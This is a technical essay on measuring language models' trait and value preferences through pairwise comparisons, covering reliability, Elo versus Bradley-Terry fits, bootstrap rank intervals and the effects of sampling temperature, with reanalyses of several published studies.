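A test with 347 comparisons per trait is more than adequate if the scores have a spread of 100 points or more. Its reliability is 0.88 at a spread of 50 points and only 0.54 at 20 points. Doubling the spread has the same effect as quadrupling the number of comparisons, so ranking traits that a model prefers almost equally may take 200,000 comparisons, while 3,500 would be enough for a model with strong preferences. Maiya and colleagues found that training on a persona greatly widened the distribution of trait scores. The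 number of comparisons that suits a trained model may therefore be too small for the untrained model it started from.

A pilot run is the practical way to find the spread. The tester subtracts the average squared standard error from the variance of the fitted scores, which leaves an estimate of the true variance. Dividing that by the variance of the fitted scores estimates the reliability from a single run:

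reliability = (variance of fitted scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of fitted scores.

Researchers who work with human judges call this coefficient scale separation reliability.

### What human judges need

In education research, comparative judgement is an alternative to marking. Teachers or examiners see two essays at a time and pick the better one, and a Bradley-Terry fit turns their choices into scores. The method has the same structure as a trait test, with essays in place of traits. Researchers have studied how much data it requires.

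Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, analysed 49 such assessments. They concluded that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per essay and a reliability of 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, obtained the original data of 101 judging sessions, about a quarter of them from outside education. They advise collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items, which is 1,440 comparisons for 144 traits. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears 20 times. Both n here and the figures from Verhavert and colleagues also count appearances per item.

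Such small numbers are enough because essays differ a lot. According to Kinnear and colleagues, scores in comparative judgement typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5 units of log-odds, or 260 to 610 Elo points. Those are fitted scores, which also contain error, so we assume a slightly lower true standard deviation of 1.3. After allowing for uneven choices, the formula above then gives about 10 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 36 for 0.90. Both are within the ranges that Verhavert and colleagues found. This agreement is encouraging for the formula, but it also means that the advice won't carry over to a model with weak preferences, whose true scores are closer together. Twenty comparisons per trait leave a standard error of 78 Elo points, so if the true scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, the reliability is 0.29.

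In the human data, the number of comparisons accounted for only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability across sessions without adaptive pair selection. Reliability stayed below 0.80 in three sessions even with more than 100 comparisons per item. In all three, members of the public chose between samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza. People's tastes differ, so the judges didn't share a single order that more comparisons could have revealed.

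Disagreement between judges also affects which coefficient to trust. Kinnear and colleagues computed a split-half correlation by dividing the judges, not just the comparisons, into two groups. The median over 101 sessions was 0.79, against 0.91 for scale separation reliability. Part of the difference arises because each half has less data, which the Spearman-Brown formula corrects. But a session with nine novice judges had a scale separation reliability of 0.76 and a split-half correlation of 0.26, or 0.41 after correction. The standard errors in the single-run formula assume that all the choices come from one underlying scale, but two groups of judges may have different scales. Kinnear and colleagues therefore recommend a threshold of 0.80 for scale separation reliability instead of the customary 0.70. They also cite a recommendation from a simulation study to use at least 41 comparisons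 per item, because the coefficient is inaccurate with fewer.

### New pairs or repeated pairs

The 25,000 judgements provide about 2.4 for each of the 10,296 possible pairs. For a ranking, picking a few hundred pairs and repeating each one many times instead is usually a mistake.

In an extreme case, the tester arranges the traits in a ring and compares each one only with its two neighbours, about 174 times per pair. Every trait still appears 347 times, but the estimated gap between traits on opposite sides of the ring is now a sum of 72 separate gaps, each with its own error. The standard error of a score rises from 18.6 to 91 Elo points. With ten randomly chosen opponents per trait, however, the standard error is only about 6% larger than with all 143.

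Spreading a trait's comparisons over more opponents also reduces the error that arises when real choices deviate from the odds the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A model may pick *poetic* over *blunt* more often than their scores imply, perhaps because the two words suggest a contrast that neither suggests alone. If these deviations have a standard deviation of u in log-odds and a trait meets k different opponents, they add about u²/k to the error variance. Repeating the same pairs doesn't reduce this term. With u = 0.5, a trait's standard error is about 20 points if it meets 130 opponents, roughly the number that random pairing provides, and about 33 points if it meets ten. The usual software sets u = 0 and would report about 19 points in both cases.

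Claims about a particular pair require repeated comparisons of that pair. To estimate how often a model picks *honest* over *agreeable* to within ten percentage points, a tester needs about 96 comparisons of those two traits, so an average of 2.4 per pair is far too few. Checking the Bradley-Terry model also requires repetition. If a tester compares each pair only once, a language model that answers by coin flip will produce cycles in about a quarter of all triples, so a single round can't distinguish real cycles from chance. One compromise is to use 20,000 comparisons on random pairs and 5,000 on fifty selected pairs, 100 times each, which raises the standard error of the ranking only to 20.8 points. The repeats should use different user messages and both option orders, since repeating the same prompt without random sampling would mostly return the same answer.

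Whatever the mix, the comparisons have to connect all the traits, either directly or through other traits. If the traits split into two groups with no comparisons between them, the data contain no information about which group ranks higher. Adding 500 points to every score in one group doesn't change the predicted probability for any compared pair, so any gap between the groups fits the data equally well. Software that penalizes extreme scores will still print a complete ranking, in which both groups have the same average. Random pairing makes a split unlikely in all but the smallest tests. With 360 random comparisons of 144 traits, about one trait would be missing on average, but with 1,000 the chance of a missing trait is close to zero. A split is more likely when a tester merges experiments that have no traits in common, such as one on social traits and another on intellectual ones.

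A connected drawing still isn't enough if one group of traits wins every comparison against the rest, because the gap between the groups is then infinite. A similar problem arises with Rank Centrality, which ranks items by a random walk from losers to winners. If one item wins all its comparisons, the walk never leaves it, and every other item gets a score of zero. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Can LLMs Rank?* by adding a 1% chance of jumping to a random item at each step.

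### Choosing pairs adaptively

A comparison provides the most information when both traits are equally likely to be chosen, so a tester can save comparisons by pairing traits whose current scores are close. Adaptive methods do this by updating the scores as results arrive and using them to choose the next pairs. They can save more when the scores are more spread out. With a standard deviation of 150 points, random pairs already provide about 77% of the information that perfectly matched pairs would, so even an ideal algorithm saves less than a quarter of the comparisons. At 300 points, it could save almost half.

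Adaptive studies have reported very high reliabilities. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment cast doubt on such figures in 2015. According to *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, his report traced the problem to the adaptive part of the algorithm. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello later had one group of examiners judge adaptively chosen pairs from a set of 150 school essays and another group judge random pairs from the same set, as *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes. Kinnear and colleagues cite this work as showing that adaptive pairing inflates scale separation reliability, and their own data fit the claim.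 Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, the average reliability was 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without.

To see how the inflation arises, suppose a model finds all 144 traits equally attractive, so the correct reliability is 0. After 20 random comparisons per trait, chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 78 Elo points. The tester then splits the traits into an upper and a lower half by score and collects 400 more comparisons per trait, all within the halves. The upper half's average is 124 points above the lower half's by chance, and the later comparisons can't correct this because none pairs an upper-half trait with a lower-half one. But the extra data still shrink the reported standard errors, and the single-run formula now gives a reliability of 0.92 instead of 0.

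Actual algorithms regroup the items as they go, so the effect is weaker than in this example, but the cause is the same. The algorithm uses chance results to choose which traits to compare, and then rarely tests the gaps those results created. The ranking may still be good, but a tester can't trust the reliability coefficient. To get a better estimate of reliability, the tester can run the whole adaptive procedure twice from scratch and correlate the scores, or check the ranking against a separate set of random pairs.

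### Why running Elo updates stay noisy

The formula 2/√n applies to a fit that uses all the data at once. If a program instead updates Elo ratings after every comparison, their error eventually stops falling.

The cause is the fixed step size K. Suppose a trait's rating has reached its true value and its opponents are about equally strong. The next result still moves the rating up or down by K/2. The only force that pulls it back is that an overrated trait wins less often than its rating predicts. For near-even choices, each point of excess rating lowers the expected result by c = ln 10 / 1600 = 0.00144, so each comparison removes a fraction K × c of the existing error and adds new noise with a variance of K²/4. The two effects balance when

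error variance ≈ K² / 4 / (2 × K × c) = K / (8 × c) ≈ 87 × K.

At K = 32, a common value in chess, the error has a standard deviation of about 53 Elo points. The formula doesn't include the number of comparisons, so the error would be the same after a million as after a few hundred. Old results gradually lose their influence on the rating, and its error is as large as that of a Bradley-Terry fit to about 43 comparisons per trait.

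| K | Long-run error, in Elo points | Comparisons per trait that give the same error in a full fit |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 53 | 43 |
| 16 | 37 | 87 |
| 8 | 26 | 174 |
| 4 | 19 | 347 |

A smaller K lowers the noise but makes the ratings slow to move from their starting value. At K = 4, a trait that starts at 1000 but should be rated 1300 would still be at least 40 points short after 347 comparisons. A full fit avoids this tradeoff. A tester who has only an Elo program can get most of the benefit by running it on many random orderings of the same comparisons and averaging the final ratings.

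This could matter for one of the main results in *Open Character Training*. Maiya and colleagues found that the average correlation between the trait rankings of their three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the *loving* persona, and they interpret the rise as convergence. They cite Arpad Elo's 1978 book on chess ratings for their scoring method. If the true scores of the untrained models have a standard deviation of 50 points, a full fit has a reliability of 0.88, and a measured correlation of 0.44 implies a true correlation of about 0.50. With running updates at K = 32, the reliability is only 0.47, and the same 0.44 implies a true correlation of about 0.93. In that case the three models would have been nearly alike before training, and most of the rise would come from better measurement of stronger preferences. This reading is probably wrong, since the untrained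 models seem to differ in recognisable ways (Gemma 3 4B favoured *excitable* and *anxious*, and Qwen 2.5 7B *methodical* and *formal*). But a Bradley-Terry fit to the existing judgements would settle the question without new data.

The choice between methods that use all the data matters much less. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that simple scores did worse than fitted models in only about a fifth of cases. When every item is compared with every other equally often, ranking by wins gives the same order as ranking by Bradley-Terry scores.

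### A ranking of 3,302 values

The longer the list of traits, the fewer comparisons each one gets from the same amount of data. On the AI Alignment Forum, a researcher posting as Tim ranked 3,302 values, including "dramatic craft", "copyright respect" and "self-preservation", for several language models. The data came from a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, who wrote 43,960 user questions that each set two values against each other. A model answered each question, and an automatic grader rated how strongly the answer expressed each value. Tim treated each question as a comparison and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, with an extra term for questions whose wording favoured one value.

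Each value appears in about 27 comparisons on average, and the questions cover at most 0.8% of the 5.4 million possible pairs. By the formula above, the standard error of a score is at least 67 Elo points, and two values need to be about 190 points apart before their order is clear. The number of comparisons also varies between values. When Tim listed the most highly ranked undesirable values, he included only those with more than about 30 comparisons.

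Tim tested the scores by fitting the statistical model 50 times on random samples of 90% of the questions and predicting the outcomes of the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok-4, compared with 50% for guessing. So even 27 comparisons per value can produce a useful ranking if the language model's preferences are strong.

Weak preferences, more than a lack of data, can explain why the ranking for o4-mini predicts its choices poorly. When a model's preferences are weak, its choices are close to coin flips, and even perfectly known scores predict them badly. If the true scores are normally distributed, an accuracy of 62.4% fits a standard deviation of about 100 Elo points and a reliability of about 0.7. Unlimited data would then raise the accuracy only to about 65%. Held-out accuracy mainly measures the strength of the preferences, so a tester also needs the reliability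 to know whether the ranking is repeatable.

The strongest preferences raise the opposite problem. In Grok-4's ranking, "dramatic craft" is 7.1 units of log-odds above "narrative restraint", which implies odds of about 1,200 to 1. Twenty-seven comparisons per value are too few to measure such odds directly. The estimate comes from adding smaller gaps along chains of other values, so it depends on the assumption that gaps add. In GPT-4.1-mini's ranking, the gap between the same two values is 1.73, or odds of between 5 and 6 to 1. We can safely say that Grok-4's preference is much stronger, but not that it is 200 times as strong.

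Tim also tested the rankings in longer conversations, using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model questions another and a grader scores the transcript. He ran four conversations for each of 20 pairs of values, choosing pairs for which the ranking predicted a clear preference. The preferences in the conversations matched the ranking more often than chance, and did so more often for pairs with large gaps than for pairs with small ones. Tim calls the work an interim note and warns that the sample is small.

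More data would help, but matching the character test's 347 comparisons per trait would take about 573,000 questions. Merging the values into about 250 broader ones would give the same precision with the existing questions, although the ranking would then miss any differences within each group. Tim tried only a light merger, to 2,940 values, which raises the average from 27 comparisons per value to 30.

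### More comparisons or better ones

A ranking may be unstable because it rests on too few comparisons or because the model's choices contradict each other. Pokharel and colleagues set out to separate these two causes. They measure contradictions with a coefficient of consistency that Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940. It is based on the number of cycles among triples of items and runs from 0, for the largest possible number of cycles, to 1, for none. They measure stability with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

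One simulation with 30 items varied the number of pairs while keeping the quality of the choices fixed. The consistency stayed at about 0.86, while the agreement between two rankings rose from about 0.55 with 20% of the pairs to 1.0 with all of them. Agreement reached 1.0 only because both rankings drew on the same set of outcomes, so they were identical once they used all of it. Rankings based on separate data agree less. When Pokharel and colleagues simulated new outcomes for each ranking and set the consistency at 0.5, the agreement was about 0.55 for 20 items and 0.79 for 100. Each item was compared once with every other, so items in the longer list had about five times as many comparisons.

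They then asked three small open models to decide which of two households needed housing more urgently, or which of two emergency patients a doctor should see first. They sampled 40% of all pairs, twice for each model. These are the results for 698 families and 500 patients:

| Model | Consistency, families | Agreement, families | Consistency, patients | Agreement, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
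| Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.880 | 0.90 | 0.895 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 0.82 | 0.885 | 0.84 | 0.896 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.930 | 0.82 | 0.897 |

Qwen's choices for the families contained the most cycles but produced the most stable ranking. These results support Pokharel and colleagues' conclusion that a tester should measure both cycles and stability. The differences in agreement for the patients are too small to rank the models, especially with only two runs each. An agreement of 0.90 means that 5% of pairs changed order, after about 200 comparisons per patient. Agreement may be lower for entirely new comparisons, because about 40% of the pairs in one run also occurred in the other and the models ran with very little random sampling.

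They advise taking about 30 items, comparing every pair (435 comparisons) and computing the consistency before running a full test. If consistency is high but the rankings disagree, the tester needs more comparisons. If it is low, they write that more data won't fix the problem, but both their simulation and Qwen's results show that more data does improve the ranking, even though it doesn't remove the cycles. Low consistency can also mean that the items are close together, since random choices between equally attractive traits produce many cycles too. The tester has to repeat some of the pairs to find out whether this is the cause.

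Pokharel and colleagues also argue that the models' errors don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but their evidence doesn't support this. In their simulations, the share of triples that form cycles falls as the list grows, while in the real data it stays at roughly 2% to 5%. The simulated items are equally spaced, so a longer list covers a wider range and most triples become easy to order. The real lists are random subsets of the same households and patients, and a random subset has on average the same share of cycles as the full set, whatever process produced the choices. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the Bradley-Terry model describes a language model's choices well enough for its standard errors to hold. A tester can check this by comparing the predicted odds with the observed odds for a few dozen heavily repeated pairs.

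## Bootstrap intervals on ranks

If a tester doubts the Bradley-Terry standard errors, the comparisons themselves can supply an estimate of the error. In a bootstrap, the tester draws many new data sets from the original one, recomputes the ranking each time, and takes the variation between the results as an estimate of the variation between real repetitions. For a trait ranking the steps are:

1. Choose the unit to resample, such as a single comparison, or a user message together with all the comparisons that used it.
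2. Draw units at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original data. Some units will come up several times, and about 37% won't come up at all.
3. Refit the Bradley-Terry scores to the resampled comparisons, with the same average score as before.
4. Rank the 144 traits by their new scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a trait's 2,000 ranks are the ends of its 95% interval.

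The same resamples also give intervals for the scores and for the gaps between them.

### Which unit to resample

The bootstrap should resample whatever unit a real repetition of the test would draw afresh. If every comparison uses its own random user message, the single comparison is a suitable unit. But suppose a tester has only 20 messages and uses each one for 1,250 comparisons. Each message raises some traits' scores and lowers others', and the shifts for any one trait have a standard deviation of, say, 100 Elo points. Averaging over 20 messages reduces this to 100/√20 = 22.4 points. Combined with the 18.6 points of ordinary error from 347 comparisons per trait, the total standard error is √(18.6² + 22.4²) = 29 points.

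Resampling single comparisons treats the 1,250 uses of a message as independent. Every resample then contains all 20 messages in nearly the same proportions, so the messages' effects hardly vary between resamples, and the bootstrap estimates the error at about 19 points. A nominal 95% interval for a score would contain the true value only 79% of the time. Resampling whole messages, each with all its comparisons, raises this to about 93%.

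With 20 units, the interval contains the true value less than 95% of the time because 20 is a small number of units. If the differences between units are normally distributed, it contains the true value about 90% of the time with ten units and about 85% with five. A tester with 500 messages but only five wordings should therefore show the results for each wording separately rather than rely on resampling the five, and a tester with one fixed wording cannot resample wordings at all.

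### Reliable rankings with vague ranks

A ranking can be reliable as a whole while the position of each trait remains uncertain. For example, if the true scores of 144 traits have a standard deviation of 52 points and each measured score has a standard error of 18.6 points, the reliability is 0.89. A 95% interval for a score extends 1.96 × 18.6 = 36 points either way. If the true scores are normally distributed, just over half of them lie within 36 points of the average, so the interval for a trait in the middle covers about 74 of the 144 places.

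With a true spread of 174 points, the reliability is 0.98, but the rank interval for a middle trait still covers about 26 places. The score interval is slightly wider in this case, about 40 points either way, because the choices are less evenly split. Traits near the top and bottom have more precise ranks because fewer traits have scores close to theirs.

### Why ranks are hard for the bootstrap

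The usual bootstrap theory covers quantities that change smoothly with the data, as scores do, but ranks change in jumps. If *gentle* leads *kind* by one point, a few comparisons can swap them. Where 20 traits lie within a few points of each other, a small change in one trait's score can move it up to 19 places.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, found that the bootstrap gives the right distribution of ranks when all the true scores are much further apart than the error. It also performed satisfactorily in a simulation with ten evenly spaced items, even though neighbouring items differed by only a tenth of the noise in one observation. But when some items are tied or nearly tied, the bootstrap distribution doesn't converge to the correct one, no matter how much data the tester collects.

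This happens because resampling adds noise a second time. A fitted score is the true score plus an error, and a resampled score is the true score plus that same error and a new one. The original error has little effect on an interval for a score, whose width depends only on the new error. But it affects ranks, because it determines which traits appear to be close together. Suppose five traits have the same true score. Each should finish in each of the five places equally often, with an average rank of 3 and a variance of 2. Hall and Miller calculated that if one trait's fitted score is one standard error too high by chance, its average rank over the resamples is 1.95 and the variance is 1.4. The bootstrap therefore ranks the trait too high and understates the uncertainty in its rank.

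Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) proved in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods* that percentile intervals for ranks miss their stated coverage when more than two items are tied. Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) add in *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* that the coverage falls towards zero as the number of items grows.

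That result depends partly on how ties are ranked. Tied items all receive the best rank they share, so if 144 traits are tied, each has a true rank of 1, but most will hardly ever come first in a resample. Real traits are rarely tied exactly. If their true scores differ by tiny amounts, each trait has a definite rank, but the data contain almost no information about it. In that case, for 144 traits with normally distributed scores, a 95% percentile interval contains the correct rank about 74% of the time. With an error of 18.6 points, coverage is about 89% at a true spread of 20 points and 94% at 52 points, although at 52 points it drops to about 90% for traits far from the middle. Percentile intervals are therefore nearly right for a model with clear preferences and too short for a model with weak ones. They are also slightly shorter than the earlier calculation suggests. At a spread of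 52 points, the interval for a middle trait covers about 68 places instead of 74, because the extra noise spreads out the resampled scores and fewer fall within any given range.

Hall and Miller's remedy is to resample fewer units than the data contain. They tried it on a ranking of 75 secondary schools in New South Wales by the share of exams that earned a credit. The ordinary 95% intervals covered more than 14 places on average. Resamples of 35.5% of the exams gave intervals that were 58% longer, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. Most of the increase comes from the smaller resamples, whose scores have 1/√0.355 = 1.68 times as much error, so the length of the interval depends heavily on the chosen percentage. Hall and Miller give a rule for choosing it, but they admit that one factor in the rule isn't the only reasonable choice. They also resampled single exams, although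 a pupil normally sits several. Resampling whole pupils would have been better and would probably have made the intervals longer still.

Hall and Miller found another problem with resampling whole units when there are many more items than units. A genetics study may rank thousands of genes with data from 20 to 200 people. Resampling people creates chance correlations between genes, which are small for any two genes but add up over a long list. Hall and Miller therefore suggest resampling each gene separately. Traits can't be resampled separately in a trait test, because every win for one trait is a loss for another. But a test with 144 traits and 20 messages also has many more items than units, which is another reason to use hundreds of messages.

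### Building rank intervals from gaps

Mogstad and colleagues apply the bootstrap only to the gaps between scores, where it works, and derive the ranks from the gaps. In one example, they rank five commuting zones in the United States by upward income mobility. Linton scores 0.608, Gordon 0.443, Trenton 0.433, Jordan 0.413 and Albany 0.331. To find Trenton's possible ranks, they compute intervals for its gaps to the other four zones, wide enough that all four contain the true gaps with 95% probability. Linton is clearly above Trenton and Albany clearly below. The intervals for the gaps to Gordon and Jordan include zero, so Trenton could rank above or below either one. Its possible ranks are therefore 2nd to 4th.

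An item's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of items clearly above it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number clearly below it. The method doesn't require the distribution of the ranks, so ties don't invalidate it.

Each interval has to be wider when more gaps must be correct together. For a single pair chosen in advance, the required gap is still 1.96 standard errors, or 52 points. Placing one trait among the other 143 raises the multiplier to about 3.4 and the required gap to 89 points. Comparing all 10,296 pairs at once raises them to about 4.5 and 117 points. This last comparison gives simultaneous intervals, which have a 95% probability of all 144 containing the correct rank. With 144 separate 95% intervals, about seven would miss the correct rank on average, so a claim about the whole list needs simultaneous intervals.

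The table shows how many of the 144 places the interval for a middle trait covers, according to these calculations.

| True spread, in Elo points | Reliability | From the trait's own score interval | From its gaps to all other traits | Simultaneous for all traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.89 | 74 | 129 | 139 |
| 174 | 0.98 | 26 | 61 | 78 |

At a spread of 52 points, the simultaneous interval excludes almost nothing. Much of its width is needed for its guarantee to hold even if all the traits are tied. When the errors are equal, 4.5 is also the multiplier in Tukey's HSD, a classical method for comparing every pair in a set of averages. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) reports that, when there are no ties, rank intervals based on Tukey's method contain the true ranks clearly more often than their stated confidence level. However,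 *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrap rank intervals for institutions such as hospitals, because the differences between institutions tend to be small and the intervals are too short.

The best method for a trait ranking depends on the ratio of the true spread to the error. If the spread is several times the error, percentile intervals describe the uncertainty well and the guaranteed intervals are needlessly wide. If the two are similar, only the guaranteed intervals are safe, and they will usually show that the data don't determine the order of the traits.

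*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes an R package that computes the guaranteed intervals from only the scores and their covariance matrix, the table of their error variances and covariances. A tester can estimate that matrix by resampling whole messages and refitting the scores, which deals with both the resampling unit and ties. The paper demonstrates the package on the 2018 mathematics scores of 37 countries in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, with an interval from 7 to 23 for its rank alone. In the simultaneous version, Germany's interval ran from 7 to 24, while Colombia's contained only last place.

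Bootstrap intervals can also be unreliable for items that people or models rarely choose. Bazylik and colleagues ranked Australian political parties from a survey in which each respondent named one party. Among 234 respondents in Greater Melbourne, an exact method based on pairwise binomial tests put the Greens 4th and excluded every other rank. The bootstrap applied to gaps gave a range from 3rd to 7th, because some parties had too few supporters for its normal approximation to be accurate. The same can happen in a trait test to a trait such as *malicious*. If it wins only two of its 347 comparisons, about 14% of resamples will contain no wins for it, and its score in those resamples will depend entirely on the penalty for extreme values.

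### Claims about the top of the list

Developers will probably be most interested in the top few traits, and a claim about those needs its own calculation. An interval for the rank of *gentle* is enough if the tester decided in advance to look at *gentle*. If the tester reports whichever ten traits scored highest, chance partly determines which traits those are, and their scores are too high on average.

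Mogstad and colleagues therefore construct a set that contains all the true top k items with 95% probability. An item stays in the set unless at least k others are clearly above it. For the PISA mathematics scores, Chetverikov and colleagues found that 12 countries could be in the top five. Longer lists and noisier scores can make the set so large that it is almost useless. A housing programme in Seattle and King County helped poor families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for income mobility. According to *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022), a brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, all but two of the 397 neighbourhoods could have belonged to that top third. In the example with 144 traits, about 107 could be in the top ten if the true spread is 52 points, and about 36 if it is 174 points.

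The share of resamples in which a trait finishes in the top k is easier to interpret, and most readers will take it as the probability that the trait would finish there in a new run. That reading can be badly wrong when preferences are weak. If all 144 traits have the same true score, each has a 7% chance of reaching the top ten in a new run. Yet the trait that happened to score highest in the original run will be in the top ten in about 70% of the resamples, because they are all drawn from the data in which it scored high by chance.

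Shrinking the scores corrects most of this error. The tester multiplies each trait's distance from the average by the reliability R, adds random noise with a variance of R times the squared standard error, and ranks the results. The tester repeats the last two steps several thousand times. When R is near 0, every trait gets the same 7%. When R is 0.89, the results are close to those of the ordinary bootstrap. The method assumes that the true scores are roughly normally distributed, so it works less well when one trait is extreme.

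Rank correlations can be high even when the first place is unstable. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ranked 20 prompts by how accurately three small open models answered questions with them. For each of five random seeds, they drew a different subset of the questions and used it for all 20 prompts. The models ran without random sampling, so only the choice of questions changed. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems:

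| Model | Questions | Mean Spearman correlation | Seeds won by the most frequent winner | Pairs of seeds with the same winner | Overlap of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50 | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 47% |
| Phi-3-mini | 50 | 0.76 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 60% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50 | 0.46 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 10 | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 200 | 0.88 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 200 | 0.91 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 10 | 77% |
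| Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 | 0.67 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 10 | 37% |

Du and colleagues put the agreement on the best prompt with 50 questions at around 40%. This is the share of seeds in which the most frequent winner came first, so with five seeds it can't fall below 20%. The chance that two seeds agree is lower, between 10% and 30%. Five seeds are too few to show whether more questions help. For Mistral, the number of agreeing pairs of seeds went from three to six to two as the subset grew from 50 to 100 to 200 questions. But the contrast with the correlations is clear, especially for Phi-3-mini with 200 questions. Du and colleagues attribute the contrast to the small differences among the good prompts, since the models consistently did badly with the poor ones.

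They propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound, defined as mean accuracy minus one standard error. When they tested the choices on held-out seeds, this rule did better than choosing by the plain mean in six of 18 settings, worse in four and equally well in eight, so its benefit is unproven. The rule would change little in a trait ranking, where the traits closest to first place have similar standard errors.

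Trait rankings have the same weakness at the top. Among 144 normally distributed true scores with a spread of 52 points, the highest leads the next by about 18 points on average. The error in measuring that gap is 26 points, so with an average lead, the runner-up would outscore the leader in about a quarter of runs, and other traits may overtake both.

### What to report

For each trait named in a claim, a tester should publish the score and the rank, each with its interval, and the probability of being in the top k. In the example with a spread of 52 points, an entry might read "*gentle*: score 1,100 (1,064 to 1,136), rank 6 (2 to 21), in the top ten with a probability of 75%". The score interval is needed because a rank can be uncertain even when the score is precise. The tester should fix k before seeing the ranking, because it's easy to find a cut-off that makes a favourite trait look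 good.

Readers also need to know the resampling unit, how many units there were, and whether the confidence level applies to each trait's rank interval separately or to all of them at once. A description such as "95% bootstrap interval, 2,000 resamples" gives none of this information. The number of resamples only affects how precisely the tester calculates the percentiles, so a tester who resamples five wordings 2,000 times still has data on only five wordings.

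These intervals are for the true score, not the score of the next run. A second run has its own error, so a range for its score has to extend 52 points either way instead of 36. For the same reason, a claim that a trait rose between two checkpoints needs an interval for the difference.

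## Repeated runs and sampling temperature

The simplest check on a trait ranking is to run the same test again and compare the results. Differences between runs show the effect of the model's random choice of words, and of the trait pairs and user messages if the tester draws new ones. They can't show the effect of the instruction, the judge or the surrounding task, because those stay the same.

How much two runs differ also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. A tester can make a ranking more repeatable by lowering the temperature, without changing the model.

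### Temperature and one-word answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each position it computes a score for every possible token. The software divides these scores by the temperature T, converts them into probabilities and draws a token at random. Suppose the model has to answer with a single token, 1 for *gentle* or 2 for *blunt*, and write "gap" for the score of the first token minus the score of the second. The probability of *gentle* is then

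P = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)).

At T = 1 this is the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, and the gap is the log-odds of choosing *gentle*. Lower temperatures magnify the gap. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

| Gap | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 62% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 92% | 100% |
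| 1 | 73% | 88% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Two separate answers to the same question agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². For a gap of 0.5, this probability is 53% at T = 1, 61% at T = 0.5, 86% at T = 0.2 and 100% at T = 0.

The same thing happens to a whole ranking. Halving the temperature doubles every gap, so a lead of 87 Elo points at T = 1 becomes 174 points at T = 0.5 and 434 at T = 0.2. For example, a model with weak preferences might have trait scores with a standard deviation of only 20 points at T = 1. With 347 comparisons per trait, its ranking has a reliability of 0.54 at T = 1, about 0.82 at T = 0.5 and about 0.96 at T = 0.2. The tester does learn the order of the traits more precisely at lower temperatures, but at T = 1 the model still chooses between most traits almost evenly.

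For one-token answers, the tester can undo the magnification by multiplying the fitted scores by T, which turns the 434 points back into 87. This doesn't work at T = 0, where a gap of 0.1 and a gap of 2 both produce the same answer every time. Scores from two checkpoints are comparable only if the tester used the same temperature for both or converted the scores this way.

Repeating an identical prompt at T = 0 adds almost no information. Suppose a tester runs each of 2,500 pairs ten times, for a total of 25,000 comparisons. If the model gives the same answer all ten times, the data contain only 2,500 independent results. Each trait then has about 35 results, which gives a standard error of 59 Elo points. Software that treats all the comparisons as independent will report 18.6 points, which is too small by a factor of √10. A bootstrap will also underestimate the error unless it resamples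 whole pairs.

Low temperatures also magnify any lean towards the first or second option. Suppose a model leans towards the first option by 200 Elo points, or 1.15 in log-odds, and prefers *gentle* to *blunt* by 0.5 in log-odds. At T = 1, it picks *gentle* 84% of the time when *gentle* comes first and 34% of the time when it comes second. The average over both orders is 59%, so the preference is still visible. At T = 0, the model always picks the first option, so the average is 50% and the data no longer show the preference.

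### Reading the probabilities directly

Some providers report the probabilities of the most likely tokens together with the answer, so the tester doesn't need to sample. If the model gives token 1 a probability of 0.56 and token 2 a probability of 0.34, with the rest spread over other tokens, the gap is ln(0.56 / 0.34) = 0.50. One query is enough to find this. A tester who had only sampled answers would need about 430 of them to estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.1. (The tester has to check whether the provider reports the probabilities before or after dividing by the temperature.)

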